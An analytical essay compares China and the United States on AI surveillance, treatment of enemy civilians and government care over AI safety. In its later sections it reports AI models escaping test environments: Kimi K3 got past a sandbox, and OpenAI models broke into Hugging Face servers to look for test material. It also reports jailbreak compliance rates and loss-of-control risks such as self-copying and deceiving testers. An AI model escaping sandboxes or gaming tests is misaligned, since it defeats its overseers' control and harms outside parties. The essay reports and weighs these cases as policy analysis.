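OpenAI has found similar projects among its own users. In February 2025 it banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to help develop a tool for reporting to the Chinese authorities on protests in Western countries. In October it described a user, apparently linked to a government body, who had asked for help with a proposal for a system to track the journeys of Uyghurs and other people the police considered "high-risk". OpenAI could not see whether anyone had built the system.

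Other evidence suggests wider adoption. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute reported in December 2025 that Chinese technology companies were selling AI censorship tools to other firms, and that the state was backing models in minority languages, which would make it easier to monitor Uyghurs and Tibetans. Two months earlier, the Jamestown Foundation had described the use of DeepSeek in public security systems. Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, the police can use its models without the company's help, just as the PLA can.

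Chinese models also censor their own answers. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu reported in 2026 that DeepSeek and Baidu's chatbot each refused about a third of a set of political questions, while American models refused very few. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, looked for AI-written text in public documents from both countries. The American and Chinese averages were close, at 5 and 7 percent. The strongest signal came from China's internet regulator, where a detector flagged about 13 percent of the text in 2026. This suggests that the officials who write the censorship rules use language models for paperwork, but it is weak evidence that they use them for censorship.

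Most of this evidence concerns what officials want, buy or test. No study seems to have measured yet how language models affect arrests or protests, as Beraja and colleagues did for facial recognition.

### Elected governments also buy mass surveillance

Steven Feldstein, of the Carnegie Endowment, found in 2019 that 51 percent of advanced democracies used AI surveillance, compared with 37 percent of closed autocracies. Rich countries can afford more technology, and his count includes traffic and border systems as well as political policing. American companies also sell to repressive governments and, according to CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), often accommodate repressive uses of their technology abroad. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that American companies had done much to design and build China's surveillance system.

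These facts refute the idea that voters keep governments from buying the tools, but the claim about ruthlessness is about how governments use them. Davenport's *State Repression and the Domestic Democratic Peace* describes an American example. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, relaxing the limits on wiretaps and searches of personal records. It set some of the powers to expire to head off resistance. When a draft of a second, harsher act leaked in 2003, conservatives as well as civil liberties groups objected, and by September 2005 over 400 communities had passed resolutions against parts of the two acts.

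The restraint was slow and depended on leaks. The NSA began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk after the 2001 attacks, but most voters learned of it only when Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013. Two years later, a court ruled against the programme and Congress ended it. For more than a decade, voters couldn't use elections to stop the programme because they didn't know about it, and an AGI could do a lot of harm in that time. Still, no comparable correction has followed in Xinjiang, where the government denies the abuses and punishes people who report them.

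American restraint also protects citizens better than foreigners. The government detained thousands of people after the 2001 attacks, many of them immigrants. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to search foreign students' social media and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. Selectorate theory predicts this weaker protection for people who can't vote.

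### Control with less violence

Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman argue in *Spin Dictators* (2022) that most modern autocrats prefer manipulation to terror. These autocrats control television, buy off critics and stage elections to convince most people that they are competent. By Guriev and Treisman's count, 60 percent of the autocrats who took power in the 1970s ruled mainly through fear, compared with under 10 percent of those who took power in the 2000s.

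This weakens the prediction that an autocrat with AGI would kill or imprison large numbers of people, because persuasive AI would make manipulation easier. But Guriev and Treisman treat Xi's China as closer to the older type, and the repression in Xinjiang supports their view. Manipulation also leaves people under a government they can't remove, with less chance of finding out what it has done. In *The Promise of Democratic Pacification*, Davenport calls repression "pacified" when both killing and restrictions decline, and "tamed" when killing declines but restrictions continue. A spin dictatorship tames repression, so the harm mostly changes form.

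A ruler made secure by AI might need even less violence. In the usual model of repression, which Davenport sets out, a government represses when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and protest raises the benefits. If AI prevented protests, there would be less reason to use force. But AI also reduces the drawbacks by making each opponent easier to find and punish. Suppose 10,000 people protest each year and the police catch 10 percent of them, or 1,000. If AI halves the number of protesters to 5,000 but lets the police catch 40 percent of them, arrests double to 2,000.

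The limited evidence links digital surveillance to more arrests. In a 2021 study of an earlier Chinese police computer network, Xu Xu found that local governments with more digital surveillance arrested more activists. They also spent less on public goods, because they had less need to keep everyone else content once they could identify their real opponents.

Even if violence fell, citizens would have fewer ways to seek redress. A ruler who could detect every protest before it started could also prevent the kind of civil resistance that has helped end severe repression elsewhere.

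## Testing the claim against the record of war

Under selectorate theory, foreigners have little reason to expect mercy from an elected government. The record of war mostly fits this. Democracies repress their own citizens less than dictatorships do, but they have not been clearly gentler with enemy civilians.

### Which governments attack civilians

*Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (2006), by the political scientist Alexander Downes, uses statistics on wars between states from 1816 to 2003 to work out when governments use violence against civilians. Downes built the dataset himself, according to Kinsella's review *Targeting Civilians in War and Killing Civilians* (2008). He counted both direct attacks on civilians and methods of fighting that fail to distinguish them from soldiers.

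Governments attacked civilians mainly in wars of attrition and wars to annex territory. In a war of attrition, each side tries to wear the other down. As losses mount, a government becomes desperate to win and to save its own soldiers, and making the enemy's population suffer can look like a way to do both. In a war to annex territory, the attacker may kill or drive out the inhabitants because they could rebel later.

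Elections have not always kept states from killing civilians in war. Downes's *Restraint or Propellant?* (2007) compares the civilian deaths that states caused in wars from 1900 to 2003 and finds that democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill over 50,000 civilians. In wars of attrition, democracies killed about as many civilians as autocracies, and perhaps more. His 2008 book, *Targeting Civilians in War*, concludes that democracies have been especially likely to target civilians when desperate. In the Boer War of 1899–1902, for example, Britain fought guerrillas in South Africa by burning farms and holding families in camps. About 28,000 Boers died in the camps, most of them children, along with many thousands of Black Africans.

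The result for 50,000 deaths is weaker evidence against democracies than it looks, because only a powerful state can kill that many people in another country. Britain and the United States were among the strongest states of the century and fought in both world wars.

*Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2006) examined wars between states from 1900 to 2003, taking relative strength into account. It found no evidence that a country's type of government affected how many civilians it intentionally killed. Signing the Hague or Geneva Conventions, the main treaties on the conduct of war, made no detectable difference either, even for democracies. States killed more civilians in long wars, in wars of attrition, in wars against guerrillas, and when they had expansive aims.

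These results held when Valentino and colleagues left out the world wars. Some of them differ from what Downes found in 2006 using different methods. Downes recorded only whether a state had victimised civilians, while Valentino and colleagues counted deaths. Downes also left out states that he judged unable to kill enemy civilians.

Elections therefore probably don't make states treat enemy civilians much better or worse. A small difference could go unnoticed because there have been few wars between states to compare. Democracies do tend to treat prisoners of war less harshly, with some notable exceptions.

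### How voters can make a war harsher

Voters punish both defeat and casualties. Against a weak enemy, an elected leader can usually avoid both without attacking civilians. Downes counts the Gulf War of 1991 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003 as such cases, because civilians died in both but were not the targets.

In a long war against a strong enemy, an elected leader has to choose between sending more soldiers, accepting defeat and using harsher methods. Harsher methods, such as a blockade that starves the enemy's civilians, may lose the fewest votes. A dictator can more easily survive heavy casualties, and so may feel less pressure to avoid them by harming civilians. The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. If elected leaders feared losses that much, they should also pick easy wars that kill few civilians, but Downes found that they did not.

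Marius Bales and Max Mutschler argue in *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point* that political systems do matter. They think elections, courts and a free press make democratic leaders answer for civilian deaths, while autocrats use accurate weapons to make civilians suffer, as Russia has done by striking Ukraine's power grid. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates launched over 25,000 air raids on Yemen between 2015 and 2022, and more than a third hit civilian sites such as farms, markets and hospitals.

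Bales and Mutschler's most useful comparison is between Saudi and Emirati air strikes in Yemen and those in Syria. When the two countries attacked the Islamic State group in Syria under American targeting rules, they concentrated more narrowly on military targets. The rules probably helped, but they also had less at stake in Syria than in Yemen. Elected governments in Washington and London sold Saudi Arabia and the Emirates many of the weapons they used in Yemen. Bales and Mutschler accept that Israel, which still holds elections, has caused immense civilian harm in Gaza, and suggest that weaker checks on its leaders may be part of the reason. These cases are good evidence that autocracies can use accurate weapons cruelly, but weaker evidence about autocracies in general, because Bales and Mutschler chose cases that fit the argument.

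### What Americans and Chinese tell pollsters

Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested how much killing American voters would accept by recreating the choice President Truman faced in 1945. For *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), they showed invented news stories about a war with Iran to a representative sample of Americans. In the scenario, as Washington Monthly describes it, Iran has attacked an American aircraft carrier, Congress has declared war, and 10,000 American troops have died. The president can continue the ground war, which would kill another 20,000 Americans, or bomb Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city, to force a surrender.

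Sagan and Valentino gave three groups different versions of the bombing: a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million, or a conventional attack that would kill 100,000. When the toll was 100,000, most people preferred bombing to the ground war, whether the strike was nuclear or conventional. At 2 million, or 100 Iranian civilians for every American soldier saved, almost half still preferred bombing, and about 60 percent said they would approve if the president ordered it.

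Another version of the experiment offered a peace deal that would leave Iran's supreme leader in place as a spiritual figure without political power. Preble (2017), in *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, reports that 41.1 percent chose the deal, while 40.3 percent chose a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians even though the deal was available. Almost 70 percent of those who supported bombing agreed that Iranian civilians shared responsibility for the deaths because they had not overthrown their government.

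Sagan and Valentino conclude that public opinion is unlikely to seriously restrain a president who is considering nuclear weapons in wartime (Stanford News, *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons*, 2017). But people may answer differently about an imaginary war than a real one, and no general or politician in the survey scenarios argued against the strike. In an article carried by Iran Daily, researchers who more recently put a similar scenario to Americans found that most civilian and military respondents opposed the strike. Voters might restrain a president, but foreigners would be unwise to rely on it.

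*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides some evidence on what Chinese people think about military AI. The survey covered 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries between January and March 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). The uses ranged from finding supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. Respondents also said whether they agreed that war is sometimes necessary to protect their country's interests.

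| Average answer (1 to 7) | Six uses of AI | Autonomous lethal defence | War sometimes necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.39 | 4.98 | 5.54 |
| Taiwan | 5.30 | 5.06 | 4.39 |
| United States | 4.88 | 4.31 | 5.04 |
| United Kingdom | 4.61 | 3.89 | 4.77 |

Of the nine countries, China had the highest average support for the six uses and the highest average belief in the necessity of war. But respondents in democratic Taiwan gave almost the same answers about AI, and only about 5 percent of the variation in support was between countries, so the type of government can't explain much of it. In every country, including China, support was lowest for the autonomous lethal system. Jungherr and colleagues caution that the averages are only roughly comparable across countries.

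Chinese respondents may also have been guarded. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* reports that over 90 percent of people in China supported the Party when asked directly, but only 50 to 70 percent did in list experiments. In a list experiment, researchers ask people only how many statements on a list they agree with. Half the people get a list with the sensitive statement added, and the difference between the two groups' averages is the share who agree with it. Averages of 2.0 without the statement and 2.6 with it would mean that about 60 percent agree. Military AI is a less dangerous topic than the Party, so the distortion may be smaller. It is also unclear which answer about AI a cautious person would consider safe.

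### Chinese and American wars since 1979

China fought its last major war in February and March 1979, when it invaded Vietnam with more than 200,000 troops. It wanted to punish Vietnam for overthrowing the Khmer Rouge, China's murderous ally in Cambodia. The PLA captured several border towns and withdrew within a month, destroying bridges, factories and large parts of the towns as it left. Vietnam accused Chinese soldiers of massacring villagers, and there is no reliable count of the civilians who died.

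Since then China has mostly coerced its neighbours without going to war. Border fighting with Vietnam continued through the 1980s, and in 1988 the Chinese navy killed 64 Vietnamese in a clash over a reef. China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan in 1995 and 1996. In 2020 its troops fought Indian soldiers hand to hand in the Himalayas, and 20 Indians and at least four Chinese died. Its coast guard rams Philippine boats and fires water cannon at them, and since August 2022 the PLA has held large exercises around Taiwan.

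Over the same period the United States invaded Grenada, Panama, Afghanistan and Iraq, fought the Gulf War, and bombed Serbia, Libya and the Islamic State group, among others. In 2026 it attacked Iran from the air. Jungherr and colleagues note reports that AI helped select targets in that campaign, allowing American forces to hit an unprecedented number in a short time, and that civilians died. The Costs of War project at Brown University estimates that more than 400,000 civilians have died violently in the wars that followed the 11 September 2001 attacks. All sides caused these deaths, including many caused by insurgents and other governments. Even so, American wars since 1979 have clearly done more harm to foreign civilians than Chinese ones.

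That comparison is weak evidence of which government is more ruthless, because the United States had far more opportunity to fight. It has bases and allies around the world, while for most of this period China could not have sustained a war far from its borders. Two equally ruthless countries might each attack civilians in one war out of five. The one that fights ten wars would probably do so about twice, while the one that fights a single war would have an 80 percent chance of never doing so.

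China also put much more pressure on the Philippines and Taiwan after it built a large modern navy and coast guard. So its earlier restraint was probably due in part to weakness, and a China with AGI would not be weak. The same reasoning applies to the United States, which used force more freely after the Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 left it without an equal.

Military strength may be more dangerous in an autocracy's hands. Chae argues in *Military Capacity and State-perpetrated Killings during Internal Conflicts* that greater strength can either reduce or increase the killing of civilians. Soldiers in a weak army are more desperate and harder to control, but a strong army can kill more effectively if its government wants civilians dead. In internal conflicts from 1990 to 2011, autocracies with greater military capacity killed more civilians. This finding supports the claim about ruthlessness,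 but it covers only wars within a country. It might still be relevant to Taiwan, which Beijing regards as part of China.

### Who may decide to use force

Chinese military writers have published many doubts about AI. In 2024 Sam Bresnick, a CSET researcher who studies PLA contracts, examined 59 Chinese-language journal articles by officers, defence academics and engineers. These writers worried that the PLA lacked good data and adequate testing, that enemies could hack or deceive its systems, and that commanders could not trust or understand the results. Some of this may be an argument for bigger research budgets, but they were writing for Chinese readers and had little reason to make the PLA look weak.

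The Party has political reasons for caution too. Political officers share authority with commanders throughout the PLA, and giving real discretion to a machine or a junior officer would weaken the Party's control. But the PLA also doubts its own officers' judgement, which gives it a reason to rely on software. Keeping decisions at the top makes an accidental war less likely, but it doesn't prevent the top leader from ordering something cruel.

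American policy also gives the military a good deal of freedom to use autonomous weapons and AI. A Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before use, but the directive does not ban them. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to write AI contracts that allow any lawful use, the central issue in the department's dispute with Anthropic.

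The two governments have agreed on one limit. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had said this in 2022, but China had not. The statement is useful because it gives officials in both countries something to cite against a proposal to automate a launch. But it isn't a treaty, includes no means of checking compliance, and covers only the final decision. A president or Party leader with ten minutes to act on an AI system's warning of an attack would formally be in control, but might have no practical way to question the warning.

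China's declared policy on nuclear weapons in general is more restrained than that of the United States. Since 1964, China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, a promise the United States has never made. Nobody can verify such a pledge in advance, and a government could drop it in a crisis.

China looks more restrained on autonomous weapons than it is. Since 2018 it has supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but to meet its definition a weapon must, among other things, be impossible to stop once started and able to evolve on its own. A drone that chose its own victims would fall outside the definition if it could be switched off. China's proposal would also let countries develop the weapons it bans them from using.

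The United States opposes a new treaty and says existing law is enough. In December 2025 it was one of a handful of countries to vote against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, while China abstained. Support for voluntary rules has also weakened. Both countries endorsed a general call for responsible military AI at a summit in The Hague in 2023. Only the United States endorsed a more detailed document in Seoul in 2024, and neither country signed the declaration at the next summit, in Spain in February 2026. As of late 2026, no treaty specifically limits either country's autonomous weapons, and their official positions give little reason to expect much more restraint from one than from the other.

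### A state with no equal

A state that alone had AGI might win its wars quickly and lose few soldiers. It would then rarely face the long wars of attrition in which Downes found democracies at their worst. Elected governments could then be fairly restrained, as they have been against weak enemies. The period before one country pulled clearly ahead would be more dangerous, because a government that feared losing the race might become desperate.

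The wish to annex territory would remain. Beijing claims Taiwan, whose 23 million people mostly don't want to live under its rule, so Downes's theory gives a specific reason to fear how China would use overwhelming power there. The same reason would apply to any government, elected or not, that wanted land whose inhabitants rejected its rule. Donald Trump, for example, refused for a time to rule out taking Greenland by force.

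The only rough precedent for one country alone holding a weapon this important is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The United States used its first two bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, killing between 110,000 and 210,000 people, at the end of a long war in which it wanted to avoid invading Japan. This fits Downes's account of desperation. Preble reports that in a November 1945 poll, 53.5 percent of respondents approved of dropping both bombs, and another 22.7 percent wished Truman had quickly dropped many more. Only 4.5 percent opposed using them at all.

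Truman was more restrained than nearly a quarter of the public. On 10 August 1945 he ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his permission, and told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. The United States did not use the bomb in the next four years, even when the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but on terms that Moscow rejected.

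The American nuclear monopoly is good evidence that a government can have a unique weapon and not use it to conquer the world, but much weaker evidence that elections were the reason. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and 50 in mid-1948, too few to be sure of defeating the Soviet Union, whose army could have overrun much of Western Europe. Truman's conscience may have mattered more than his voters. No dictatorship has ever had a nuclear monopoly, so we can't compare how one would have behaved.

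Voters did restrain the government in another way. They wanted their soldiers home, and the American armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.6 million in 1947. Robotic forces would weaken that restraint.

AGI would also give its owner many more choices than the atomic bomb gave Truman. He could threaten to destroy cities or carry out the threat, and either was hard to hide. A government with AGI might instead disable a rival's weapons, bribe its officials or take over its networks, perhaps without killing anyone or revealing who was responsible. It could therefore dominate other countries with much less bloodshed than a nuclear war, but its own voters might never learn enough to object.

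## Testing the claim against each government's care over AI safety

Pressing ahead with an AI system that might escape its operators' control would endanger people everywhere, including in the country that built it. A government without competitive elections might be more likely to do this because it punishes people who bring bad news, or less likely because rulers used to controlling everything have good reason to fear a machine they can't command.

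### Secrecy and the first weeks of COVID-19

On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned former classmates in a private chat about patients with an illness that looked like SARS. Four days later the police made Li, who would die of the disease in February, sign a statement that he had spread false rumours. On 14 January the head of China's health commission told provincial officials in a confidential call that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS. The government waited until 20 January to tell the public that the virus was spreading between people.

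Short delays matter when something is spreading. Shengjie Lai and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2020 that China would have had 66 percent fewer COVID-19 cases in the first wave if it had brought in its controls a week earlier.

After officials covered up SARS in 2003, China's government built a computer network so that hospitals could report unusual infections straight to Beijing. But in Wuhan, local officials told hospitals to report to them first. An official who reports a disaster may take the blame for it, and no independent newspaper or opposition party will expose an official who keeps quiet. Managers of a Chinese laboratory whose model had copied itself onto outside servers would face a similar choice, as would the city officials who had backed the laboratory.

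Elected leaders also hide information. Donald Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward in February 2020 that the coronavirus was deadlier than flu, while playing it down in public. More than a million Americans died, and China's harsh controls kept its reported deaths far lower until late 2022. Over the whole pandemic, the comparison doesn't clearly favour elected governments. But China's concealment did its damage early in the outbreak, and it may only be possible to stop a runaway AI system at the start.

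American laboratories also keep secrets. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing their shares in it. OpenAI dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported it. Chinese journalists would find it much harder to force such a change at a company the government wanted to protect.

### The Party's own reasons for caution

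The Party has spent decades making sure that no army, church or company in China can act independently of it. An AI that gathered resources and pursued its own goals would be a rival for power. *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory*, in the South China Morning Post, raised this worry years ago, arguing that the Party could end up worse off by winning the AI race. Xi also has no fixed date for leaving office, so he may have more to lose than a president who has to leave within a few years.

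However, fear makes leaders careful only about dangers they have heard of. Suppose a Party leader would stop a project if the chance of losing control reached 10 percent, while an American president would tolerate up to 20 percent. If the true chance is 25 percent and the president's advisers report it accurately, the president stops. If the Party leader's subordinates are afraid to admit how bad things are and report 5 percent, the Party leader lets the project continue and takes the greater risk, despite being more cautious than the president.

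Both arguments can therefore be right. The evidence has to show whether the Chinese government worries about losing control of AI, and whether it would find out in time if that happened.

### What Chinese rules check

Since August 2023, China has required companies to register generative AI services for the public that could influence public opinion. Before registering, a company has to assess its model's safety. A national standard lists 31 risks to look for, in five groups. The first group covers breaches of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to subvert state power. The others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

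The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers it samples must be acceptable. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them. Finally, it needs at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of these, so a company can't pass with a model that refuses everything.

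None of the 31 risks covers a model deceiving its testers, copying itself or resisting being switched off, so a model could pass every test and still be dangerous in these ways. The exemption for models used only internally is another gap, because a model might first escape control during internal testing.

Some of these rules protect ordinary people, for example from discrimination or the misuse of their personal data. The political rules mainly protect the Party, and they are why Chinese chatbots refuse so many political questions. The system might still help with other risks, because it has given officials experience testing models and the power to block a release. They could add tests for loss of control without passing a new law.

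In May 2026 China's internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks with much less supervision than a chatbot. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that developers are supposed to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and leave the final decision to the user.

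| Chinese measure | What it covers | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and testing of public services | Political content, discrimination, privacy, reliability | The Party, then users |
| Guidelines on AI agents | Detecting and stopping improper actions | Users and the public |
| AI safety frameworks | Many risks, including loss of control | Everyone, but only as advice |

None of these measures binds the PLA. The registration rules cover services for the public, and civilian regulators wrote the rest. China's cybersecurity and data security laws leave military networks and data to the Central Military Commission. The PLA may have strict safety rules, but it does not seem to have published them. American civilian rules don't generally cover the armed forces either, but the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is public, so outsiders can at least compare the military's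 conduct with it.

### Official warnings about losing control

Chinese regulators have been writing about the risk of losing control of AI for over two years. Their September 2024 safety framework said they could not rule out a future AI obtaining resources, replicating itself and seeking power. The Straits Times reported that the next version, a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes a newer framework that also warns of AI progress accelerating itself. In July 2026, Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control".

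The strongest warning came on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal. Qing Yuan (2026), in *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance*, writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint. Qing adds that in an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. Qing also warns that military command systems leave less time for decisions, so an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict.

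According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some may read the passage as the journal's own view, jacquesthibs adds. *Qiushi*'s website reposted the passage on 27 November, so the editors evidently stood by it. A Party journal would also be unlikely to print such a warning if the leadership considered the idea absurd.

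Qing's remedies are milder than the warning. Qing recommends laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans, along with room for industry to experiment, but does not call for slower development. Qing would start international cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief, which would leave the most dangerous systems until later.

New legislation has been slow. The State Council included a draft AI law in its plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as the news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. These standards could close the gap for internal models if they cover training and testing as well as release. But these are only promises, and the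 agency's statement does not show what the law would require or whether it would apply to the army.

Some official talk of AI safety is about foreign threats. In September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. A government can take that danger seriously and respond by building its own models faster.

### What Chinese laboratories do

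Chinese companies have made safety promises, but they publish less about their testing than the leading American ones. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary commitments to test their models for dangers. In 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory helped write a framework for frontier risks that sets limits for dangerous abilities. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight developers on safety. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, but none of the Chinese companies got better than a D, and neither did the American companies Meta and xAI.

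An American government testing centre reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. The centre belongs to a government that wants customers to avoid DeepSeek, and both Chinese and American models have changed a great deal since. The test covered misuse by people, not the risk of a model escaping control.

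More direct evidence came in August 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 got round the limits of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. American models have done similar things, so the case shows that Chinese laboratories face the same problem, not that Chinese models are worse.

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, and Zhou Li (2026) points out in *From Technological Change to Global Governance* that the leading models of DeepSeek and Zhipu are too. A developer can't recall a published model after finding a fault in it, and anyone can remove its safeguards. Zhou reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 beat the leading American models on a test of finding software vulnerabilities, so such models could do considerable harm.

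On the other hand, publishing weights makes secrecy harder. British testers could examine Kimi K3 without relying on Moonshot's account of it. Foreigners may therefore know a good deal about the dangers of China's published models but almost nothing about its unreleased ones.

Chinese scientists can discuss the dangers openly, at least in general terms. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences tells a People's Daily commentator why safety should come first with superintelligence. Zeng works at the academy's Institute of Automation, which has also done AI research for the PLA. A scientist's warnings don't necessarily affect what their institution builds. An employee would need much more courage to report that a particular Chinese company had lost control of a model than to give a general warning.

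### The American record

Judging only by what they said at a gathering of leaders in Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi, who is unelected, was more cautious about AI than Trump. *Trump warns against robust regulations* (Bloomberg) reports that Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Xi called on the United States and China to deal with AI's risks together.

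Neither government wants its companies to slow down. Trump says that slowing down would help China catch up (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). When Anthropic called for slower development, China's state-run Global Times dismissed the idea as a "Cold War" tactic.

American companies have nevertheless agreed to more outside scrutiny than Chinese ones are known to accept. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from the non-profit METR access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can ask for narrow cuts to their reports but can't veto the reports. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups in November. These arrangements are voluntary, so a company could end them if they became inconvenient. China's standards let developers commission outside assessments,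 but The Straits Times notes that Beijing has not proposed placing independent monitors inside companies.

The United States also has some binding rules. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. In December 2025, Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. If VandeHei's account of the NSA's secret testing is right, the administration has also held back the release of several models. That would be a stronger safety measure than any the Chinese government is publicly known to have taken, and it would fit badly with Trump's speeches.

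The biggest difference is in what the public learns about accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could exploit software flaws. Staff had relaxed the models' safeguards but had not given them direct internet access. The models escaped the test environment, inferred that the model-sharing site Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke into its servers. OpenAI disclosed this within days.

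*Who Should Take the Blame If AI Gets Out of Control?* (Zhong Yan, 2026), an article on the *Qiushi* website, is the best Chinese account of the case. Zhong compares the models to a student who climbs out of an exam to search the teacher's desk for the answers, and blames the accident on America's lack of attention to safety. The article is also an unintended argument for American openness, because it relies on what OpenAI itself disclosed and Zhong discusses no comparable accident at a Chinese laboratory.

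Chinese companies may have had fewer such accidents or may have kept them quiet, and the number of public reports is not enough to tell which. If American and Chinese laboratories each had ten accidents, but the American ones disclosed eight and the Chinese ones disclosed one, the American record would look eight times worse. Chinese network operators must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours, so the government might learn of an escape quickly. But a company would first have to recognise the incident and admit it, and the rule does not require the authorities to tell anyone else.

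The record therefore offers little evidence that Chinese leaders care less than American leaders about losing control of AI. It offers much better evidence for a narrower worry, that people outside a Chinese laboratory would learn of a dangerous system later than people outside an American one. The American advantage comes more from a free press, courts and companies' own choices than from fear of the next election, since few voters have ever punished a president over AI safety.

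### The talks between Washington and Beijing

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start new talks on AI safety. Earlier talks under Joe Biden had produced only one meeting, in Geneva in May 2024. Former American officials say the talks give Washington a valuable view of China's progress and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This is a good reason for Washington to attend, but it also gives Beijing a reason to reveal as little as possible.

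China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September, as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the talks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Xi visited Washington a few days later. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to hold regular talks, with another round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

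The September agreement is easy to confirm because both governments published it in nearly the same words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two versions side by side. The main difference is that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. But by 17 November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

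A well-staffed channel is useful only if officials are willing to use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing also can't pass on a warning that a laboratory manager was too frightened to send.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent describes an agreement that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes. In the same interview, Bessent gives a narrower version, that no major military operation should start without a human. Under the narrower version, a commander could approve an attack and leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets.

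Either version would go beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But the details come from American officials, and China's short record of the meeting adds little. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Washington had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the leaders met that month. They are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

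## Choosing a policy while the claim is uncertain

Since 2020 the United States has kept out some Chinese students, blacklisted companies and restricted chips, often citing military-civil fusion (MCF). It has acted without waiting for proof that a Chinese AGI would be worse than an American one. The measures can make sense even if the claim about ruthlessness is false, because any government that might have to fight the PLA has a reason to keep useful technology away from it. But whether they help depends on how the technology spreads.

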